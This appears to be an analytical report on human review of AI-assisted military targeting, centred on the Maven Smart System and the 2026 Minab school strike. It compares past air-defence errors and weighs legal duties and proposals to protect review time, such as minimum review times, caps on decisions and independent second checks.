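Manson's reporting suggests that the software has already taken over more than clerical work. The developers of MSS described a decision loop that involved people at six points. With MSS, computers were replacing them at three of those points, and people were becoming supervisors at a fourth. Manson gathered this in 2023 and 2024, so the numbers may have changed. A commander still makes the final decision to strike. According to GZERO Media, Manson is concerned that the process now moves so fast that the ability to verify or cross-check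 is "quietly eroding".

Collecting data by hand was slow, but an analyst who fetched three reports from three offices would see their dates and might notice that all three relied on one informant. The analyst could miss these details if the reports were already merged into a single marker on a map.

The same interface can also make cross-checking easier. If the radar track, video and intercepts for a building are all one click away, an analyst can compare them in a minute rather than hours. But a reviewer who clicks "accept" 80 times an hour is unlikely to open many of these sources, so whether MSS improves review depends on whether commanders give analysts time to check them and whether analysts do so.

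#### Accuracy of people and software

Tech Brew reports that, as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in US military tests, and human analysts about 84%. If 60% of the software's labels were right, 400 of every 1,000 would be wrong. If reviewers judged right and wrong labels alike with 84% accuracy, they would reject 336 of the wrong labels and approve the other 64, along with 504 correct ones. About one approved label in nine would then be wrong, compared with four in ten if reviewers approved everything.

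The 60% may instead mean that the software found 60% of the objects in the test images and missed the other 40%. In that case, the figure does not show how often the software labels a farm vehicle as a tank. The two interpretations have opposite implications for civilians, and a single accuracy rate is not enough to tell which is correct.

Kraus writes that Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. CSIS says that MSS has improved dramatically since the 2023 and 2024 exercises, but gives no newer accuracy rate. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed and worked with its developers to fix it. This is a good example of human review working, but the soldiers were in an exercise, were looking for faults, and had the developers at hand.

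Better object recognition would not establish who is in a building, but it might save lives. Kraus reports that one member of the Maven team blamed delays in deploying AI for the US drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. Nobody can test that claim directly. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis of Maven's early use in Somalia for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm had increased and found no evidence that the software had reduced it. This is a reason to doubt confident promises of precision, but it is weak evidence that AI caused the increase. The number of strikes or the rules for approving them could also have changed, and operators in Somalia found the first version so useless that they disconnected it.

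#### Training

The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. People can learn this, as the soldiers who noticed the effect of the weather did, but it takes experience with the system's failures. If the counts of Maven's users are comparable, at least four in five users started using it after May 2025.

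Stenson (2026) reports in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* that in March 2026 the Army was developing a standard eight-hour, hands-on course for soldiers who operate MSS. Eight hours is probably enough to learn the controls and how to build a display, but it leaves little time to practise on wrong recommendations. A trainee who spent all eight hours reviewing recommended targets at 45 seconds each would see 640, including about six errors if one in a hundred were wrong.

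Intelligence analysts and legal advisers also receive professional training outside this course, and the Army plans to teach MSS to mid-career officers at its staff college. But the software spread faster than the training. Mike Clowser, who leads the Army's training plan for Maven, said the Army was fielding it so fast that it needed to deliver training as quickly as possible. The first week of lessons for instructors ended on 27 February, the day before the war in Iran began.

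## What investigations of mistaken strikes show about review

On the first morning of the war in Iran, US missiles destroyed a primary school in Minab, a town in the south of the country. Investigators of such a strike can trace the error to the step of target review where someone should have caught it, which nobody can do from overall strike rates. They can't calculate what share of errors review catches, because they start from errors that got through, and hardly anyone writes a report when an analyst removes a mistaken target in time.

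### The Minab school

Two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school on 28 February 2026, less than a minute apart, according to a teacher who survived. Airwars (2026) puts the death toll at 157 to 168, including at least 123 children, and has identified 157 of the dead by name. Iranian officials first reported 168 deaths. In April the local prosecutor lowered the total to 156: 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus.

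The missiles apparently hit the building they were meant to hit. A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September 2026 that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact", according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). The mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the neighbouring naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report. If the mission is right about the point of impact, the error was in identifying the target, and a better estimate of blast damage to nearby buildings would not have prevented it.

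The school building had once been part of the base. Satellite images show that it got separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and a play area is visible on Google Earth by 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Reuters found that the school was also listed in a local business directory and had a website with photographs of its pupils.

The US target record was years out of date. Officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs US operations in the Middle East, created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to a New York Times report that Airwars quotes. Gizmodo, citing the same newspaper, says the agency had labelled the school a target and that investigators did not yet fully understand how the bad information reached CENTCOM.

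At least one analyst noticed the new layout in 2019 but recorded it in a system that wasn't connected to the main military intelligence database, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Bloomberg's sources were officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The Decoder relays a Los Angeles Times report that also describes a missed note. The US military therefore had the correct information for about seven years, but the people choosing targets didn't see it.

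#### What the US inquiry has found so far

The military opened a formal investigation in March, after a preliminary assessment found the US at fault, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026). The investigators planned to interview everyone involved, from planners to the people who carried out the strike. Their findings reached CENTCOM in April, KEYT reports. An official blamed the later delay on the need to look further into failures that went back years and involved several layers of the process. The Jerusalem Post, citing CNN, reports that the military had also put off a review of the intelligence (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*).

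Admiral Cooper told Congress in May that the incident "correlated with a US strike", but he called the site an active IRGC base and did not accept responsibility. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress wanted the findings published. Airwars's assessment, last updated on 8 October 2026, still listed the US position as "under investigation", with no civilian deaths conceded.

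Bloomberg's September report is therefore the fullest account of the findings. Its sources named four contributing causes: flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. The title of Erfan's summary describes the Pentagon as blaming AI, which goes well beyond Bloomberg's account.

Nobody has published who reviewed the target in the Iran school strike, when they last reviewed it, or how long they spent on it, so any specific review time is a guess. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) writes that people usually review each planned target again 24 to 48 hours before an attack. Albergotti's sources, mostly former officials, did not know whether anyone had asked for a closer look at this one.

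It is also unclear how long the school had been on a target list. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, the staff added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the war, and the school may have been one of them. If it had been listed for years, successive reviewers had many chances to correct the error. If it was a late addition, a few people may have picked it from an old map and had it struck with a cruise missile within weeks.

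### Explanations for the Minab error

Every account includes stale data, but that can't be the whole explanation. The US limit on the age of intelligence should have sent the target back for checking, and its failure is harder to explain.

#### Imagery and missing warnings

Albergotti's sources blame human analysts, who they say missed changes in the satellite imagery and public information about the school. They think AI would have been unlikely to make the same mistake because it can process far more material. Without a recent image to compare with the old one, reviewers had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

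This is a fair argument about what software could do, but it was published in March, before Bloomberg reported that Maven had not flagged Minab. Some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people have missed.

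If Bloomberg is right, some of the CENTCOM staff relied on Maven for a check it wasn't making. They saw no warning and may have taken that as a sign that the record was sound, which would be reasonable only if the software would have warned them of a problem. The experiments with soldiers and students did not test this form of automation bias, because they gave participants a recommendation they could disagree with.

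CNN's sources gave a different account, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. They said the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff repeatedly ignored them for "expediency". The two accounts may concern different programs. Both could also be true if the platform showed a general alert about the age of a record but nothing warned anyone that this building had become a school.

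How to prevent a repeat depends on whether the system showed an alert. If it didn't, better software could help a great deal. If staff clicked past alerts, adding more would achieve little unless the system also blocked approval until someone had re-verified the target. It would also help to know how many other targets carried the same alert, because a warning on 900 of 1,000 targets would do little to help a reviewer decide which to check first.

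#### Cuts to civilian-protection staff

The Pentagon once employed people to look for this kind of problem. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a programme launched in 2022 that called for real-time mapping of where civilians were and deeper analysis of the risks before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. CENTCOM's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026). Bloomberg reported that the department as a whole cut such staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20, and that no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

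It is unclear whether the old team would have caught the error. Officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the previous year, but current and former staff later told ProPublica that nobody can know whether a stronger team would have prevented casualties in Yemen and Iran. The staff's view is more convincing for a single building, because even ten people could not have looked closely at everything. At 70% utilisation, ten people would have needed about 18 eight-hour days to spend an hour on each of the roughly 1,000 targets struck on the first day, and the one person who remained would have needed 179 days.

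Planners who expect a war could plausibly have eighteen days to prepare, though not for targets added in the last week. The team could also have started with sites next to civilian buildings. A former military building beside a base, with its own entrance and a playground, would have been a natural one to check closely. So the cuts probably lowered the chance of catching the error, though outsiders can't estimate by how much.

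#### Tempo

According to Bloomberg, the order for an extensive assault came in the final days of February, which left the staff much less time to finalise targets than in earlier conflicts. They used Maven to do in minutes some work that had once taken hours. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that AI moved the faulty intelligence into operational decisions faster and left fewer opportunities to verify it, though AI did not necessarily create the errors.

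Time pressure can't explain why the record was wrong in the first place, because the error went uncorrected for about ten years when US forces were not attacking Minab and had no need to hurry. But it may well explain why nobody corrected the record in the last week of February. The most direct evidence for this is the "expediency" that three anonymous sources described to CNN. The unreleased report could confirm or refute their account.

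### More time at the final approval

The officer who gave the final approval might have saved the school by spending an hour on the Minab folder instead of a minute, depending on what information the officer could see or look up.

| What the reviewer has | Effect of a longer review |
|---|---|
| The old label and an old image | None, because everything in the folder agrees |
| The same folder and an alert that the intelligence is old | Helps only if the reviewer can get the site checked again |
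| A recent image beside the old one | Could expose the new walls and playground within minutes |
| A connection to the analyst's 2019 note | Could expose the error in the time it takes to read the note |

In the first case, an hour of careful reading might even make the reviewer more confident, because several documents based on the same outdated record would agree with one another.

Updating the target information would not have required an enormous staff. If an analyst needed ten minutes to compare old and new images of one building, 1,000 buildings would take 167 hours, or one working day for 30 people spending 70% of their time on the task. Many targets contain several buildings, however. If 1,000 targets had seven buildings each, matching the number of detonation points at Minab, the same 30 people would need about seven working days. A force could do this comfortably for a list it had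 built over years, but it would struggle if the order to attack arrived only two days before the strikes.

Time would therefore have been most useful before the final approval, when someone could still have requested a new image or searched for the name of the school. At the final approval, extra minutes help if the reviewer can use them to get new information and can delay the strike while waiting for it.

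The staff might also have limited further harm after the strike. A US official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had struck the site of the school (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Officers who knew this within hours could have paused attacks on other targets with equally old records, but nobody has disclosed whether they did.

### Two air-defence errors

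Crews have much less time to assess an aircraft that seems to be attacking than a building on a planned target list. Official inquiries into two air-defence shootings describe what crews did with very little time and a computer display in front of them. Neither system used modern AI, but both gave people processed data on which to base a decision to fire.

#### The Patriot battery and the British Tornado

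In March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry in 2004.

The Patriot system had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed it heading for the battery. The crew sent an electronic friend-or-foe query and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired because they believed they were defending themselves. The board found that their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

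The crew were too trusting, but they had few ways to discover their error. The rules for classifying a missile were very broad because the designers had based them on weapons from all over the world, not on the threat from Iraq. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace. Neither a missile nor an aircraft with a faulty transponder would reply to the crew's query, so the missing reply was weaker evidence of a missile than it seemed. The board thought that the Tornado's equipment had probably failed.

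False alarms were also bound to happen. In a 2005 report, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties during the campaign. If Patriot systems had misclassified only one sortie in 10,000, crews would have faced about four false alarms. According to the British inquiry, the crew had trained to recognise generic threats but had not trained to identify false alarms.

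If the object had been a missile, a delay could have killed the operators, so it would be unfair to conclude that they should simply have waited. Tighter classification rules and a working link to headquarters would have made the minute they had more useful, without requiring them to risk waiting another.

#### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official US investigation.

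In this case the ship's combat system, Aegis, correctly recorded an aircraft that was climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code, but members of the crew told the captain that it was descending towards the ship and gathering speed. One operator had also reported a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The investigators thought that code had probably come from another aircraft at the airport where the airliner had taken off.

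Fogarty's team found that Aegis had worked as designed. They suggested that once the crew believed an F-14 was approaching, stress led some of them to unconsciously distort the data to fit that belief. The investigators called this "scenario fulfillment". The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He was also directing the fight with the gunboats, so he had very little time to check what his team told him.

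The crew acted against correct information from Aegis because they misread it and reported their misreading to the captain. The result resembles algorithm aversion, but nobody had decided that Aegis was unreliable. A reviewer can therefore act against correct data while believing that the system supports the decision.

Both crews needed a quick way to test the claim on which their decision depended. On the *Vincennes*, someone could have checked whether the airliner was climbing or descending by comparing two altitude readings a few seconds apart. The displays made this harder than it should have been because they showed altitude but not how it was changing. An order to trust the system more might have saved the airliner, but the Patriot crew already trusted theirs when they shot down the Tornado and killed two allies. More scepticism might have prevented that strike without helping the airliner.

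The captain of the *Vincennes* had nearly four times as long as the Patriot crew, yet he also made a fatal mistake. Two cases can't establish how errors vary with time, and both were investigated only because they ended badly. But they show why a minimum review time would be a weak safeguard if the reviewer spent that time on another task or had only a colleague's mistaken summary.

### The vehicle at Barisha

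The best-documented mistaken strike with a specific link to Maven happened near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019, during the US special forces raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, reports that most US surveillance focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

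Barakat, the only survivor, said the three men in the vehicle were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Helicopters killed his two friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results.

If this account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was in deciding what the vehicle was doing there. A more accurate detector would have made no difference, though a less accurate one might have missed the men and so saved them.

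Better detection can increase the number of mistaken strikes even if the software makes no errors. Suppose a commander wrongly judges one civilian vehicle in 20 to be a threat. If people notice 20 civilian vehicles, the commander orders one mistaken attack. If software finds 100, the commander orders five, unless there is more time or better information for judging each one. The software may also find real attackers and save soldiers' lives, which is the reason for having it.

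Nobody has published how long the commander had, what the display showed or whether anyone tried to identify the occupants. The case is evidence that a detection can lead to a fatal decision, but without those details it can't show that a longer review would have changed the outcome. The commander was in the middle of a raid and may have had no safe way to delay.

### Civilian harm in Somalia before and after Maven

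Comparing many strikes avoids relying on a single case. Shabibi's Airwars analysis, published in November 2026, found that civilian harm in Somalia had increased. It compares the periods before and after Maven arrived at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. By then, US forces had run a covert campaign of raids and drone strikes in the country for more than a decade.

The method can test the claim that Maven visibly made strikes safer, and the results count against it. It can't isolate Maven's effect, because other things changed at about the same time. In March 2017, nine months before the software arrived, President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia. US Africa Command reported 35 strikes that year, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. If the average harm per strike had stayed the same, the increase in strikes alone would have raised total harm by 80% between 2017 and 2019.

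Dividing the harm by the number of strikes would remove that distortion but leave others. Looser rules can lead commanders to attack different people in different places, such as fighters in villages instead of remote camps. Reporting may also change, since journalists and monitoring groups look harder once a campaign has drawn attention. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts such as Iraq and Syria, which suggests that local practice also differed from the written rules.

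Iraq and Syria are a useful check on the method, because Maven arrived there in the same month. The battles for Mosul and Raqqa had ended earlier in 2017, and civilian deaths from coalition strikes fell sharply the following year. Concluding from a before-and-after comparison that Maven had saved thousands of people there would be as unsafe as blaming it for the increase in Somalia.

The comparison is even weaker evidence about review time. Maven could have shortened each review, or it could have spared the same analysts hours of watching video and so given them more time to think. Either change could have occurred alongside the rise in harm. The number of strikes that involved the algorithms remains classified, so outsiders can't separate the strikes Maven influenced from the rest.

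With access to the military's records, researchers could compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months, under the same rules and against similar targets, and include the time reviewers spent on each. They would still have to find out why commanders used the software for some strikes and not others. If commanders used it mainly for strikes on moving vehicles, which are harder to identify than fixed camps, strikes with Maven could look more dangerous even if the software made each one safer.

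## Legal duties and proposals to protect review time

Under the law of armed conflict, whether a mistaken strike is unlawful depends in large part on what the people who planned and approved it did to check the target, and on what else they could have done at the time.

### The duty to verify

The central rules are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Anyone who plans or decides on an attack must:

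- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective
- take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so as to avoid or minimise harm to civilians
- refrain from the attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, a test that lawyers call proportionality

Forces must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. The US and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but Wolf thinks the duty to verify is probably also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

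Because the duty to verify covers planners, it begins long before the final approval. Wolf argues that it applies at every stage where an error could lead to an attack on civilians. For example, staff might study a factory carefully and correctly conclude that it is a military objective, then order pilots to bomb from too high to distinguish it from the civilian factories nearby. If the duty covered only the staff's study, the pilots could carelessly misidentify the factory without breaching it.

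By the same reasoning, the duty covers the choice of method for classifying targets. If a headquarters can use slow human analysis or a faster AI-assisted method that wrongly identifies more civilians as targets, it needs a good reason to choose the faster one. If the software made fewer false identifications, the same rule would favour using it. Natali Gbele's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) concludes that commanders must assess the reliability of the AI system as well as the target, and that having a human decision-maker is not enough to fulfil the duty.

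### Whether a force can plead a lack of time it created

"Feasible" means practicable or practically possible, taking into account humanitarian and military considerations. Wolf interprets this to mean that a precaution is feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantages. These include slower operations, extra staff, danger to a force's own troops and escaped targets. Wolf gives longer reviews as one example of a precaution with such disadvantages, since the same number of operators will get through fewer targets.

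An attack must meet the basic rules on distinguishing civilians from military targets and on proportionality, even when a precaution is not feasible. A lack of time can therefore excuse a shorter check, but attackers still need good reason to think a building is military before they attack it.

Critics of rapid targeting argue that armed forces choose their own tempo, so they can't use it as an excuse. Sarah Shoker and Jessica Dorsey argue in Opinio Juris that if a force speeds up its attacks before it understands where civilians are, it is doubtful whether the force took precautions at all. They add that technology can raise the legal standard by making more precautions possible. Human Rights Watch warns in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that the speed and scale of AI-assisted attacks can make meaningful precautions difficult or impossible.

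A report to the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, which both Wolf and Gbele cite, supports this position. It stated that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence on targets. That duty would mean little if a force could dismiss the people who check targets and then use the shortage as an excuse.

Commanders often have sound reasons for attacking quickly. Destroying 200 air-defence sites on the first night of a war may save aircrews and shorten the fighting, and the definition of "feasible" allows commanders to consider those benefits. A lawyer who examines the strike a year later also has information that the staff lacked.

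The disagreement is largely about how much staff time and delay the extra checking would involve. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a sworn declaration in which the Pentagon's AI chief gave the pace in Iran as 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or about 21 an hour. Spending another half hour on each would occupy about 15 people at 70% utilisation, and it would delay no attacks if the checks started early enough. The critics have a strong case on planned targets that a force has known about for weeks, because a check mostly takes staff time and a large force would struggle to show that it couldn't spare 15 people. Their case is much weaker on fleeting targets, such as a missile launcher that will drive away in ten minutes, because adding staff can't make a half-hour check possible.

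Gbele uses the school at Minab to make a similar point, citing law professor Marko Milanovic's argument that journalists identified it as civilian using only public sources. The military could presumably have done the same, but its staff would have had to find that one error among all their targets, while the journalists knew which building to examine.

### Directive 3000.09

Neither Article 57 nor the main US policy on autonomy in weapons sets a minimum review time. The latest public version of the US policy, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. Its best-known provision requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that people who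 authorise or operate the weapons must also act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) credits the directive with ensuring that such weapons work as intended, operate within geographic limits and allow people to stop them.

Michael Horowitz presented the 2023 update as a Pentagon official and later co-wrote the study of West Point cadets. He told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive sets requirements but does not prohibit any particular weapon.

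The word "appropriate" lets a commander apply a different level of judgement to an incoming rocket than to a block of flats. But it also means that no review time, however short, clearly breaches the rule. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, points out that an operator could comply by merely scanning a recommendation.

The directive also covers weapon systems, but software that only recommends targets does not clearly count as one. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that it should count if the software combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike.

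The Pentagon can also rewrite its own directive. In a letter to the armed services committees, ARI (2026) argued that federal law does not clearly stop AI-enabled weapons from selecting and killing a person without real human control. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

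Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says that a Pentagon memo in January "apparently" removed the requirement for human judgement. This is doubtful, because both Gallego and ARI still described the 2023 directive as current policy in June, and the president ordered an update to it, which he would have had less reason to do if it no longer applied.

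### Lawful attacks and the loss of restraint

Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argue that faster target production can be dangerous even if every attack is lawful. Shereshevsky explains in a piece for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) that the law of armed conflict permits attacks on military targets but never requires them. The rules developed when armed forces could find and process only some of the lawful targets, and AI may remove that limit.

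Suppose a commander expects two civilian deaths in each attack, and the military advantage is great enough to make each one proportionate. If the staff can prepare 100 such attacks, the commander should expect 200 deaths, or 2,000 if software lets them prepare 1,000 attacks. Every attack would pass review, because reviewers weigh harm against advantage one attack at a time.

No one has to attack every target on a long list, and ammunition, aircraft and politics still limit the number of attacks. A commander might also argue that more attacks in the first week will end the war sooner.

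Shereshevsky acknowledges that the argument is theoretical, and the war in Iran shows the scale involved but does not test the argument. Just Security cites an Airwars count of 17,000 targets struck by US and Israeli forces in 40 days, and Shoker and Dorsey cite Airwars' record of nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran over the same period. That is about one documented civilian death for every ten targets. If better intelligence halved the harm per strike but the number of strikes rose tenfold, total harm would be five times as high. Nobody can say how many of the 17,000 targets would have been struck without AI.

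If Shereshevsky and Shany are right, someone would have to estimate the expected harm of the whole campaign and decide how many lawful attacks were worth making.

### The congressional hearing and pending bills

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a governance institute and a university ethics centre, but nobody from the Pentagon. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

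Senators had already introduced six relevant bills in May and June. The table lists the parts that relate most closely to target review, as Just Security describes them.

| Bill | Sponsors | Effect on target review |
|---|---|---|
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act | Schiff | Names an accountable commander and requires detailed records |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Gillibrand | Sends uncertain or anomalous outputs for further human review |
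| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Kelly | Requires training and the retention of targeting records |
| RAIDA Act | Coons and Reed | Sorts AI systems by how much human judgement they need |
| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin | Bans lethal autonomous force without appropriate human judgement, with a waiver |
| WARP Act | Kelly and Cotton | Orders a study of how AI affects operators' skills and performance |

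None of the provisions that Just Security describes would set a minimum review time or limit the number of targets per reviewer. The survey raises the question of how much time, information and independence operators need, and concludes that the proposals do not address the pace and scale of AI-enabled operations.

Schiff's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), contains a strong rule on responsibility, but that rule would not give reviewers more time. It would make a designated commander accountable for each engagement "or class of engagements", however much AI contributed. The bill defines that commander as the highest-ranking officer with authority over the weapon system. Such an officer could not personally examine 21 targets an hour around the clock, and would have to rely on the same staff and summaries as before.

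The bills' best chance of becoming law is through the annual defence authorisation act. Section 1647 of the Senate version would require "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", which includes the ability to supervise a system, intervene and stop it. It would also require training in how to question and override AI outputs. Like Slotkin's bill, the Senate version would ban lethal autonomous force without appropriate human judgement, but it omits that bill's waiver.

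The House version would extend Directive 3000.09 to AI that supports or recommends decisions about force, including software for target development. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calls this a "big change". The extension would close the gap in the directive's coverage, but the new rules could still let the Pentagon decide how much time reviewers get.

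*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's had only come out of committee. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated 8 December, appears to be the negotiated text. The provisions described above come from the earlier versions, and negotiators can change or drop them before a final vote.

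### A minimum review time

ARI has proposed requiring at least five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the engagement. Commanders could waive the rule when operations required it, and it would not apply to defences against incoming rockets and shells. ARI expects commanders to set longer times where there are many civilians or the type of target is ambiguous.

A five-second minimum is very short for a review. It would let one person approve 720 targets an hour, and it is a quarter of the length of the 20-second checks in Gaza that critics condemned. Two people could meet the US Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour within the rule, with 7.2 seconds for each decision.

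For most targets, the rule would also measure the wrong interval, because it would count the time from recommendation to attack rather than the time spent on review. A force would comply even if a recommendation waited in a queue for an hour and a reviewer then approved it in half a second. In a planned attack, the aircraft's flight alone takes far longer than five seconds. The rule would therefore mainly restrain weapons that fire almost as soon as software recommends a target, which may be worthwhile, but it would not protect the review of a target list.

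ARI's evidence for the number is thin. The lower end comes from studies of drivers taking back control of automated cars, a much simpler task than checking an identification. For the upper end, ARI cites research in which delays of about ten seconds in position updates made it harder to identify forces in combat. But those delays left people with old position data, whereas a reviewer still receives live data during a pause. ARI also writes that the Patriot operator who shot down the British Tornado had less than ten seconds, whereas the British inquiry put the crew's decision time at about a minute.

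A more useful rule would count only the time a reviewer spends with the evidence open and would set different minimums for different targets. The software could keep the approval button locked until the minimum is met. A five-minute minimum would require three reviewers on duty at 21 targets an hour and 119 at 1,000 an hour.

The five-minute minimum is good at preventing batch approvals, but a reviewer can still open the file and wait for the button to unlock without reading anything. Supervisors may also treat the minimum as the normal time and pressure anyone who takes 20 minutes.

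### Caps on decisions and more staff

A cap limits the number of recommendations a reviewer receives per hour or shift. With a cap of eight an hour and 70% utilisation, the average review time is just over five minutes, about the same as with a five-minute minimum. A cap is more flexible because it lets a reviewer spend two minutes on each of seven clear cases and 28 minutes on the eighth, which the minimum would not allow.

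A cap on the number of targets each reviewer handles would require either more reviewers or fewer attacks. It would also give supervisors an incentive to manipulate the count, for example by listing a compound of seven buildings as one target. If dismissals counted towards the cap, reviewers would use up their quota on false detections, such as farm trailers that the software had mistaken for rocket launchers, but excluding dismissals could leave reviewers with hundreds of them between the serious cases. A workable rule would probably require counting each building separately and sending obvious false detections to a different team.

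Hiring more reviewers would allow longer reviews without slowing the attacks, but an armed force can't produce experienced analysts quickly. Learning to judge intercepted calls in Persian or Arabic takes years. Extra staff would also need to be combined with a cap on targets, because commanders could otherwise ask for more targets and leave each review as short as before.

The staff cuts before the Minab strike also shrank the Pentagon's centre for civilian protection from about 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to Shoker and Dorsey. The Pentagon reports that an AI assistant developed by the centre cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97% in an Army exercise, which would reduce a one-hour check to less than two minutes. If the result holds up and accuracy doesn't fall, the assistant could save more staff time than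 any hiring plan could add. Shoker and Dorsey reply that nobody has independently verified the Pentagon's claim and that saving time doesn't necessarily improve accuracy.

### Fuller review for riskier targets

A force can also save reviewers' time by matching the length of each review to the risk. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 recommendations are high-risk, and reviewers spend half an hour on each of those and two minutes on each of the others. At 1,000 recommendations an hour, this requires about 114 people on duty, compared with 714 if every target gets half an hour. This proposal saves the most time of any for a force that can't review everything thoroughly. The Senate's Section 1647 moves towards this by creating two risk tiers with different levels of required human judgement, but it sorts AI systems rather than individual targets.

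It is difficult to decide which targets are risky before anyone has reviewed them. If the software sorts targets by confidence score, those it misidentifies with high confidence will get the shortest review. The Minab school was recorded as military, so a system that relied on that label might have classed it as routine. Better criteria would be the age of the evidence, the number of independent sources and the distance to the nearest civilian building, because none of these depends on the label being right.

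Armed forces may also confuse the risk of a mistake with the value of a target. Israeli officers reportedly thought a junior militant, unlike a senior commander, was not worth an analyst's time. If the identification is wrong, the family in the house is in as much danger whether the supposed target is senior or junior, so a headquarters should set the length of review by the harm a mistake would cause. It should also fully review a random sample of the "routine" targets to find out how many mistakes its sorting misses.

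### Independent second checks

A second reviewer who hasn't seen the software's label or the first reviewer's decision can catch errors the first one missed, but needs the authority to stop the attack. Repeating a five-minute review for every recommendation would require twice as many reviewers. If only the riskiest tenth of recommendations received a second check, 12 more reviewers could handle those checks at a rate of 1,000 recommendations an hour.

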